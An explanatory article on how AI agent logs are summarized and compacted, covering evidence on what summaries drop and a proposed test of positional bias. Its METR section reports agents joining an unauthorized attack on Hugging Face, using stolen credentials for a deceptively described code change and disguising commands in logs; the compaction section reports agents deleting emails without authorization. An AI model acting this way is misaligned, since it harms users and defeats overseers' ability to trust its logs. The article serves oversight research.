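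All of these systems start with a known failure, which gives them something to search for. To write a general summary this way, a model would need a standing list of questions to check the log against, such as whether each copy moved everything it was supposed to.

### Templates

A template turns those questions into fields that the summary has to fill. Collections of labeled failures suggest some possible fields. *SearchAuditor* (2026) contains 1,243 failed runs of search agents, and experts labeled each run with its critical error, the root cause and criteria for a repair. Zhang and colleagues describe another collection that separately marks the decisive error, the point after which the agent didn't recover and the first observable sign of trouble. These can be far apart, so a summary that reports only the visible sign may send the reader to the wrong step.

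For the migration, a completed template might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisive step | 140: copied 9,412 of 9,870 rows |
| First visible sign | The two numbers in the output of step 140 |
| Later checks | Tests at step 298, which didn't count rows |
| Repaired? | No |
| Still unknown | Whether the command skipped 458 rows on purpose |

The last field is for recording uncertainty. *GenMem* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when turning past runs into lessons for future ones. A model compares correct, failed and unverified attempts, and preserves uncertainty where the logs don't contain enough evidence.

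A template should also allow for failures that aren't the agent's fault. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that coding agents can fail a benchmark task because the instructions are ambiguous, the tests are unreliable or the environment is broken.

A required field can lead a model to invent an answer, such as a decisive step for a successful run, so the template must allow "none found". None of these sources tests whether a template makes a summary more complete.

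### Do links help people?

Links are useful only if readers follow them and notice what is wrong. In interviews cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, seventeen developers described oversight in practice as spot-checking and quick judgments rather than full review.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used an existing interface that lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. One task was to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

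The second study compared three ways to condense the log. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and readers of the original migration summary could easily make the same mistake.

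In the third study, the researchers compared the standard interface with one that combined the specification with links into the full log. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Standard | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
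| Seconds taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |

The counts in the second row follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. Overall, participants caught no more errors with the linked interface. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected with the standard interface. People who accepted wrong answers were more confident with the linked interface, but this increase is uncertain because it compares 11 judgments with 11 others.

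How the researchers built the interface may explain part of this. They wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green check mark. An interface that used independent checks might do better. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

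*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which eight participants answered questions about agent logs with 93 percent accuracy using the new interface and 80 percent using an older one. The questions asked what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and what it had produced. A good interface can plausibly help people find such facts without helping them notice that an answer is wrong.

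For the migration, a link from "All tests passed" to step 298 would be accurate and would probably reassure a manager who clicked it. Participants in the second study particularly valued the lists of assumptions, and one preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. The sentence about the missing row comparison may therefore help a reader more than another link would.

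### How METR read the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A contractor and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

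The investigators' method resembled extract-then-summarize on a very large scale. OpenAI selected about 285 logs by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. It later added a larger, overlapping set by searching for the address of the message board the agents had used to communicate. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often directing many subagents, then analyzed the logs and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

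The investigators also tested the selection by drawing 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and trying to find the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators had less confidence in the analysis. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote more than a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but many passages made little sense without their context, so they often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

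The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless description. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

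Reading the original entries wouldn't always have corrected this, because about 7 percent of the logs contained tool calls in which an agent had disguised the command it ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. But a rule that selected entries by their commands would have extracted the false command, and a link in the summary would have led the reader to the same false entry.

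## Summaries that replace the agent's working history

METR's investigators could check the original logs when an AI-written analysis looked doubtful. An agent in the middle of a long run often can't, because a summary has replaced its earlier history. This replacement, called compaction, is the usual way to continue a run that would otherwise exceed the context window. Most of the evidence on compaction comes from agent runs, although one group also built long histories by joining shorter conversations.

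### One compaction, step by step

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe a typical version:

1. The scaffold keeps count of the tokens in the agent's context as the run goes on.
2. When the count exceeds a budget, a model summarizes the older history, including any previous summary.
3. The scaffold discards that history and builds a new context from the task prompt, the new summary and the latest exchange.
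4. The agent continues until it reaches the budget again.

This is incremental updating, except that the agent keeps acting between updates. The procedure keeps the task prompt and the latest exchange word for word and summarizes everything between them. It therefore favors the start and end of the log even if the summarizing model has no positional bias.

Suppose the agent in the migration compacts its history every 50 steps, and an event in the middle has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of surviving each new summary. These are its chances of still being in the context when the agent writes its final message at step 300:

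| Event | Summaries it must survive | Still in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | 0 | 100% |
| Backups turned off, step 30 | 5 | 59% |
| Outage, step 60 | 4 | 66% |
| Short copy, step 140 | 3 | 73% |
| Passing tests, step 298 | 0 | 100% |

The worst place for information is just after the instruction. Other designs summarize different parts of the history. The scaffold in *The Complexity Trap* keeps the last ten turns unchanged, while OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps the user's first message only if the summary restates it.

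Losing a fact at this stage does more damage than omitting it from a summary written after the run. If the summary drops the row count at step 150, the agent has no reason to count rows in its tests, and it may delete the old database at step 285. Its final report can't mention the shortfall either, because the agent writes it from the same compacted context.

### What the summaries add

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from the official repositories and documentation of widely used agent systems. Of these, 21 call for decisions or next steps, so the model has to work out how the task should continue as well as record what happened. The survey leaves out Claude Code and other systems with unpublished prompts.

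They then examined 667 summaries written with the prompts of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna, working on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with three runs per task. An entry in a summary counted as supported if a tool result or the previous summary established it. A separate model, Jev, judged this for all 26,881 entries:

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
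|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An unsupported entry isn't necessarily false. A to-do is a plan, so tool results are unlikely to contain it. OpenClaw automatically puts the user's instruction at the top of the pending requests, but that instruction doesn't count as a source, which probably explains part of the 86.1 percent. In a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos, 90.6 percent of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2 percent of the supported ones. Jev also tends to miss support that exists, so Min and Chen treat the percentages of unsupported entries as upper limits.

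The failed runs provide more of the evidence against these entries. Min and Chen excluded nine of the 44 because their task had a faulty reference solution. In 29 of the remaining 35, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and tool results contradicted another three.

In the most frequent pattern, seen in 15 runs, the summary rewrote a constraint. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do item, "send the friend the comma-separated movie list". The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The original instruction was still in the agent's context word for word, but the agent followed the summary's simpler version. Keeping the task prompt in context therefore doesn't fully prevent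 errors caused by a bad summary.

Other entries contained a made-up result for the agent to report, or an incorrect fact. In a task to add up payments to roommates, one summary included an amount that didn't match the transactions, and the agent used it in the total.

The figure of 29 in 35 warrants some caution. Nine of the rewritten-constraint failures came from variants of a single task. A summary that lists the next steps will also match many actions in successful runs, and Min and Chen don't report how often that happened. Some of the failures might also have occurred without compaction. Rerunning the agent without the suspect entries is a better test of whether they do harm.

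### Checking each entry for a source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, removes unsupported entries from the summary at every compaction. A program splits the new summary into entries and searches the tool results for passages relevant to each one. Jev receives all the entries and passages in one request and returns the probability that each entry contains information from a tool result or the previous summary. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The check has to be repeated at each compaction because the model kept writing new unsupported decisions and to-dos, about four per summary, while only about a fifth of the existing ones carried over to the next summary.

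They tested the method on 168 AppWorld tasks and 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which covers documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs:

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Checked summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
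| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The AppWorld gains are 15 and 12 tasks, which is fairly convincing. On OfficeBench the gains are 5 and 2 tasks, and with MiniMax-M3 the average success rate fell by a point. The improvement also depends on which model checks the summary. When the model that wrote the summary checked its own entries, the results were worse than with no checking in three of the four settings.

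The checks cost between $1.19 and $1.52 per 1,000 tasks, and the shorter summaries reduced the agent's total token use by 1 to 8 percent. The bigger drawback is lost information. In the sample of decisions and to-dos, Jev recognized only 64.2 percent of the supported entries, so the method would have deleted the rest. In one task it deleted a correct note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

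The experiments also used very small budgets, 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, to force compaction within short tasks. A summary written after 150,000 tokens might have different faults.

The method's main limitation for the migration is that it can only delete entries. If the summary leaves out the row count, checking the remaining entries can't restore it. "Copied the orders table" would pass, because the command's output supports it. A to-do such as "compare the row counts before deleting the old database" might not pass, since it is only a plan. The method could therefore delete the one entry that would have exposed the error.

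### Instructions lost over repeated compactions

In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The instructions contain three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, counted the rules missing from each summary that OpenCode agents wrote. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

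Part of this rise may come from a change in the mix of models being averaged. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. At the lowest budget, GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, compared with five for Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably accounts for many of the late summaries. But once a summary omits a rule, the model has no obvious way to recover it, because the next summary starts from the one that lacks it.

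Another experiment avoids the problem of mixing models. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) repeatedly halved the length of 20 agent configurations and reports that constraints decayed with every family of language models it tested.

Salle and colleagues found no evidence that the missing rules caused cheating. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have less reason to restate it.

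Summaries also drop some kinds of instructions more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost 6.2 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the instructions about what to leave alone. This fits the general tendency to favor content close to the stated goal.

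Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. When they added constraints to long histories of chats, tool use and online research, only 17 percent survived a single compaction on average. Their test was harder because they used mostly small or older models, inserted constraints unrelated to the surrounding text, and by default put them in the first user message. A scaffold that keeps the first message word for word would have preserved all the constraints placed there. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and the best method kept only 28.6 percent, a result that is harder to dismiss.

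When Wang and colleagues moved the constraint, model-written summaries kept it more often the closer it was to the end of the history. This is a recency bias, not a U-shape. They attribute it to the summary request, which comes right after the history. In support of this, halving the history to 50,000 tokens made summaries keep constraints more often when they were at the start or in the middle, but not at the end. Labeling a constraint as important also helped, though even then no method kept more than 38.3 percent of constraints in the tool-use histories.

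These experiments track instructions rather than errors, so they don't show how long an unnoticed fact like the row count would last. It may be lost sooner than an instruction, because nobody has told the agent that it matters.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rapidly delete her inbox. Business Insider reported the story and identified her as an AI alignment director at Meta. Wang and colleagues cite both accounts and treat compaction as the background to the incident. Compaction could plausibly have caused the deletions by dropping her instruction, but neither account is a log of the run, so this isn't established.

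The researchers then tried to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After the agent's context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue without authorizing any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five versions of that message.

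No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 percent).

The comparison with the period before compaction is weaker than it looks, because agents received the message to continue only after compaction, and some might have taken it as permission to delete even with their full history. Repeating the original instruction in that message reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is good evidence that losing the instruction mattered. The remaining 13 suggest another problem, since in at least one session the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, much like the rewritten request for movie titles.

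### Hiding old tool outputs

A scaffold can also save space without writing a summary. In observation masking, it replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. This removes a lot of text, because *The Complexity Trap* found that tool outputs made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn of one coding agent. It compared masking with summaries on 500 software bugs, using a limit of 250 turns. These are the percentages of bugs that the agents fixed:

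| Model | Full history | Masked outputs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Neither method was consistently better, and in four of the five configurations both cost roughly half as much as keeping the full history. These models are now dated, but Salle and colleagues report a similar result for newer ones. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, agents scored about the same whether or not old outputs were hidden before summarizing.

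Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suggest that a smooth summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop. If so, salience or smoothing affected how the agent behaved, but they didn't examine the summaries to confirm this. With Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

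The two methods can lose different information even when their scores are equal. Masking would remove "9,412 of 9,870" once step 140 was more than ten turns old, because the numbers appear only in a tool output, while a summary might keep them. But masking keeps every command in its original order and can't invent a completed check. The placeholder also shows the agent that something is missing, so it could run the command again.

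Benchmark scores don't always show these losses. Salle and colleagues changed the compaction budget from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. They explain that the agents' work stays in files, so an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading them. Min and Chen found larger losses, but with budgets at least 39 times smaller.

Recovery isn't always that easy. In AppWorld, agents can also look up information again, but *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that repeated compaction lowered their success rates, most sharply on longer tasks. According to *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), most compactions do only mild harm, but a few do severe damage. An average score could easily hide one compaction that removed the row count.

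### Keeping the full log

The scaffold can save the original log outside the agent's context, where compaction can't change it. Details missing from the summary can then be recovered, but only if somebody looks at the log.

Salle and colleagues tested a version in which the scaffold saved the full history to a file before each compaction and the summary told the agent where to find it. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on PaperBench stayed about the same, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each, so the fall may be partly noise. Still, access to the log didn't help, perhaps because an agent that has forgotten the row count doesn't know to search for it.

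Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for instructions by keeping them in a separate list. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint to the list, which the scaffold adds to the context after every compaction. More than 90 percent of the constraints survived in all three kinds of history. The list would never contain the row count, because the small model reads only user messages. A scaffold could keep a similar list of tool outputs selected by fixed rules, such as the "X of Y" rule, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

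Some evidence favors putting original entries back into the context instead of summaries of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, gave agents records of earlier tasks, either in full or condensed into general lessons. Altering the full records usually changed the agents' performance, while replacing the lessons with meaningless symbols often made little difference. This seems to conflict with Min and Chen's finding that agents followed their summaries too closely, but a general lesson is easier to ignore than a to-do that names the next action. Also, Zhao and colleagues studied memories carried between tasks, not compaction within a single task.

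Summarizing from the saved log each time, instead of from the previous summary, would stop losses from building up, because an event that one summary left out could still appear in the next. The hybrid method in *The Complexity Trap* partly does this. It masks old outputs for the agent but gives the summarizer the originals, though each summary still builds on the previous one.

The drawback of starting from the full log is that the model has to read more. If compaction happens after every 50,000 new tokens, a run of 200,000 tokens has three compactions before the end. Reading only the new text takes 150,000 tokens in total, while reading the whole log each time takes 300,000. For a run of two million tokens, with 39 compactions, the totals are about 2 million and 39 million, and the later full-log calls would also have to split the log into chunks.

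Using the full log is much more practical for the final report, which requires reading it only once. A separate model can write the report from the saved log after the run, no matter how often the agent compacted its own context.

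## Testing whether a summary covers key events at every position

A developer who has saved the full log can have a model summarize it in one call, summarize it in chunks and merge the results, or extract events first and summarize those. To choose between these methods, the developer needs to know how often each one reports an important event near the start, middle and end of a log. The developer can't measure this with ordinary logs, because events at different positions also differ in kind. A controlled test puts the same event at different positions in the same log and keeps everything else as constant as possible.

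This test uses agent logs, but most of the evidence on how to score it comes from news, conversations, scientific papers and videos.

### Moving one event through the same log

The test starts with 100 logs from successful runs of similar length. The planted event has to make sense at any position, which rules out a final check, for example. A short copy of the orders table works if the agent spends almost the whole run copying tables one after another, because it could reach that table early or late.

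1. Write four versions of the event, which differ in how noticeable it is and in how the run ends.
2. Insert each version at ten positions: 5, 15, 25 percent and so on, up to 95 percent of the log's tokens.
3. Remove the same amount of routine output elsewhere, so that every copy of the log has the same length.
4. Change any later entries that depend on the event.
5. Have the model summarize each copy, with the same word limit and a prompt that doesn't mention a failure.
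6. Score whether the summary reports the event and whether it gives the event enough weight.

| Version | At the copy | At the end of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, fits the outcome | "9,412 of 9,870" | A check finds orders missing |
| Quiet, contradicts the outcome | "9,412 of 9,870" | All tests pass |
| Loud, fits the outcome | The same numbers, an error and a page of warnings | A check finds orders missing |
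| Loud, contradicts the outcome | The same numbers, an error and a page of warnings | All tests pass |

Comparing positions within one version tests for positional bias. Comparing the quiet and loud versions at the same position tests for salience bias, and comparing the two endings shows whether a successful outcome leads the model to downplay the event. When the ending reveals the missing orders, a summary could mention them from the ending alone, so it should count as covering the event only if it names the short copy as the cause.

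The test also needs two controls. In one, the copy moves all 9,870 rows, so any mention of missing rows in the summary is a false alarm. In the other, the model gets only the copy command and a few neighboring entries. If it still leaves out the shortfall, the event's position in a long log can't fully explain the omission.

### Making later steps fit the error

If the copy moves 9,412 rows but a query 60 steps later still returns 9,870, a careful model could reasonably treat the first number as a display error and leave it out. Another model might report the event only because the two counts conflict. Row counts, order totals, backup sizes and the agent's own comments therefore all have to match the short copy. A good summary might also omit an error with no consequences, because such an error isn't decisive.

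An event should also leave the same number of later traces wherever it is placed. An event 5 percent of the way through a log can leave traces in everything that follows, and each one gives the model another chance to report it. This would give early events an advantage unrelated to how the model treats early text. One solution is to allow only one trace besides the log's ending, always ten steps after the event. A 300-step log has room for this even at the last position tested.

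Replaying the run from the altered step, as in *Who&When Pro*, automatically makes the later steps consistent with the change. But the rest of the run then varies with the position of the change, and the agent may repair the error. Editing a finished log keeps the copies comparable but may leave clues, such as the missing reasoning that Xu and Gao found after injected errors. A classifier that scores only the words in each entry can check for such clues. It can't compare 9,412 with 9,870, so if it finds the quiet event easily, the editing has probably left some other clue.

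### Errors that nobody planted

A model could do well on planted row counts and still miss the mistakes that agents actually make. These include misread instructions, wrong assumptions and skipped checks, and many leave no log line as clear as "9,412 of 9,870". The test therefore needs a second set of logs with naturally occurring errors.

Logs with natural errors can't replace logs with planted events, because nobody can move a natural error without changing the run around it. If a model covers fewer natural errors in the middle, those errors may be harder to recognize. Natural errors are better for checking whether the overall result carries over to ordinary use. If a method covers 85 percent of planted events but 40 percent of natural errors, the planted events are probably too easy, and even equal coverage of them at every position would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

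Natural errors also need more careful labels. Annotators often disagree about exactly which step contains the error, so a description of the mistake is a safer standard than a step number. The set should also include successful runs, or a method that always reports an error will look better than it is.

### Scoring against a registry

A registry is a list of the events that a summary should report, written before any model produces a summary. With a registry, evaluators don't have to trace every summary sentence to its source, which can create false position patterns when the matching is poor. Fox and colleagues also found that model judges were much worse at noticing omitted facts than added ones. Because the registry lists each event, the judge only has to check whether the summary reports it.

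*Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) scores each registered fact as fully covered (100), partly covered (50) or missing (0), then averages the scores. In its example, one fact is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning. A summary that mentions the app but not the routine gets 50 on that fact. It gets 100 on another fact and 0 on a third, so its overall coverage is 50.

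For the short copy, the registry could set these standards:

| Score | What the summary says |
|---|---|
| Full | The copy moved 9,412 of 9,870 rows, or left out 458 orders |
| Partial | Row counts differed on one table |
| None | The agent ran the copy commands |

Evaluators have to decide in advance how strictly to judge whether a summary covers an event. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), the judge did not count a mention of a pit stop or loose tires as covering the act of changing tires. The judge that Smyth and colleagues used for planted defects was more lenient and could accept a recognizable description of the symptom alone. Under that rule, "some orders are missing" would count even if the summary never mentioned the copy.

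Smyth and colleagues also tested their registry before running any agents. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when it saw only the relevant files, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that every listed file was necessary. The same checks would work for log entries.

The weight a summary gives an event needs its own score, since a summary can include the numbers and still describe the difference as minor. A direct test is to show the summary to people who haven't seen the log and ask them whether to retire the old server. Some of them should get summaries of the unaltered log, because otherwise a model that made every run sound risky would get a perfect score.

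### Coverage, direction and the middle

The basic measure is coverage at each position:

coverage at position p = summaries that fully report the event at p / all summaries of logs with the event at p

The multi-video study adds two measures that condense these results. Models received two or four videos at once and had to summarize each one separately. The order rotated so that every video appeared once in every position, much as the planted event appears at every position in each log.

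Its directional index shows whether a model favors earlier or later positions. With P positions, each position p gets a weight from −1 at the start to 1 at the end:

weight(p) = (2p − P − 1) / (P − 1)

directional index = sum of weight(p) × coverage(p) / sum of coverage(p)

The index is negative when coverage leans toward the start and positive when it leans toward the end. The study calculates the index for each set of videos and averages the results. A single summary either covers a planted event or doesn't, so here it makes more sense to average coverage across the logs before calculating the index.

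The middle-edge gap shows whether the middle does worse than the ends. For four videos, it is:

gap = (coverage(2) + coverage(3)) / 2 − (coverage(1) + coverage(4)) / 2

With ten positions, a reasonable extension compares the average for positions 4 to 7 with the average for positions 1, 2, 9 and 10. These three invented summarizers show why a test needs all the measures:

| Coverage at positions 1 to 10 (%) | Average | Directional index | Middle-edge gap |
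|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 86, 80, 76, 74, 74, 76, 80, 86, 90 | 81 | 0 | −13 points |
| 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 78, 76, 74, 72 | 81 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 60 at every position | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The U-shaped result in the first row has a directional index of zero because its two halves cancel out. The steady decline in the second row has no middle-edge gap. The third summarizer has no positional bias by either measure, yet it misses 40 percent of the events.

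The multi-video study found real cases like the first row. On one set of leisure videos, InternVL3.5-14B had a directional index of 0.07 percent and a middle-edge gap of −2.65 points. A gap that small, from 27 groups of videos, could be chance, but it illustrates how a signed index can be near zero even when a model does worse in the middle than at the edges.

Testing only the start and end isn't enough. Qwen3-VL-8B favored the later video when given two short household videos (8.13 percent) but showed almost no bias when given four (−0.37 percent).

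The researchers also warn that a stronger model can appear more biased. A model that writes vaguely about everything covers little anywhere, so its coverage can't drop much in the middle, while a better model may capture more detail in the positions it favors. The same could happen when comparing quiet events with prominent ones, so a small gap is reassuring only if coverage is high.

### When coverage should be uneven

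The planted event matters equally at every position, so a fair summarizer should cover it equally often wherever it appears. This doesn't hold for natural events. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of a story about a man who loses his phone while kayaking and finds it at the end. The human summary includes the recovery, while the model's summary stops at the loss. Drawing more on the end of this story would improve the summary, so it shouldn't be counted as bias.

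One method divides each article into ten segments and records which segments the human and model summaries draw on. It then measures the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far content would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other.

Suppose the four quarters of a set of logs contain 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent of the important events. A summarizer that matched this distribution would be at distance 0 from the important events and 0.6 quarters from an even spread. The distances would be reversed for a summarizer that drew equally on every quarter. Using an even spread as the standard would penalize the better summarizer.

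Agent logs rarely come with human summaries, so the registry has to serve as the standard for judging summaries. The standard matters because decisive errors in *LongRCA Bench* tended to come much later in trip-planning runs than in software-repair runs. A method that favored late events could look better on trip planning for that reason alone.

An overall quality score can't replace a separate measure of position bias, because the relationship between the two may vary by dataset. Chhabra and colleagues found that models with more position bias tended to have higher ROUGE-2 scores on very short news summaries (rank correlation 0.89) but lower scores on Reddit posts (−0.89). They compared only a handful of models, so neither correlation is precise.

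### How many logs the test needs

Suppose a method covers 90 percent of events near the start and 75 percent in the middle. The number of summaries needed at each position is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two coverage rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97, so 100 summaries per position is a sensible target.

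Ten positions then require 1,000 summaries for each version of the event, and all four versions require 4,000. If each log has 200,000 tokens, the summarizing model has to read 800 million tokens. A developer with less money could start with only the quiet event that contradicts the outcome, since that version is closest to the migration example and requires a quarter of the tokens.

Comparing every position with every other gives 45 comparisons, some of which are likely to look significant by chance. Strictly correcting for this raises the number of summaries needed to about 210 per position. Choosing one comparison in advance, such as the middle-edge gap, requires fewer summaries. With 400 summaries in each group, assumed to be independent, the test could distinguish 90 percent coverage from about 83 percent.

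Placing the event at every position in the same logs can reduce the number of logs needed. Suppose that out of 100 logs, the summary reports the event correctly at both positions in 73, only near the start in 17, only in the middle in 2, and at neither in 8. Coverage is still 90 and 75 percent, but the comparison now depends on the 19 logs where the result changed. With this pattern, about 64 logs would be enough.

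Summarizing the same few logs repeatedly helps much less than summarizing more logs, because a model tends to choose the same claims each time. If results from summaries of the same log had a correlation of 0.8, 20 summaries of each of five logs would provide about as much information as one summary of each of six different logs.

### Testing the judge

Scoring thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so most tests use a language model as the judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show what can go wrong. They had a model decide whether logs supported claims in agents' self-reports, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand without seeing them first:

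| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 67 percent of the claims, while manual checking accepted 36 percent. The two methods agreed on 56 percent of the claims, but at those acceptance rates they would agree on 45 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement.

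The table also shows that the judge accepted 81 percent of the supported claims and 59 percent of the unsupported ones. If a judge made errors at these rates in the position test, true coverage of 90 and 75 percent would appear as about 78 and 75 percent. Detecting this smaller difference would take around 2,600 summaries per position instead of 100.

A judge with a good registry should do better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge, which had to search a session's actions for support and handled only claims that simpler rules couldn't settle. Laban and colleagues gave their judges a short summary and a list of facts. GPT-4o's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.716 with human annotators' scores, compared with 0.77 between annotators. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.495, so the choice of judge matters. Scoring 200 summaries cost $6.90 with GPT-4o and $325 with the annotators.

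However, a judge can correlate perfectly with the annotators and still be too lenient, if it scores every summary higher than they do by the same amount. Developers should also report how often the judge accepts summaries that cover the event and how often it accepts summaries that don't.

The "partial" category needs checking too. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first allowed three answers, 77 percent of the judgments were "partial" and kappa was only 0.106. Counting only full coverage in the position test, and reporting partial coverage separately, is safer.

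A good way to test the judge is to give it pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they include the row count. The sentence stating the count should appear at the start of some summaries and at the end of others, since the judge may have a positional bias of its own.

### Why the judge shouldn't read the whole log

If the judge sees only the summary and the registry entry, its input is about the same wherever the event was in the log. Its errors will therefore usually make a position effect harder to see, but are unlikely to create one. This no longer holds if the judge reads the full log.

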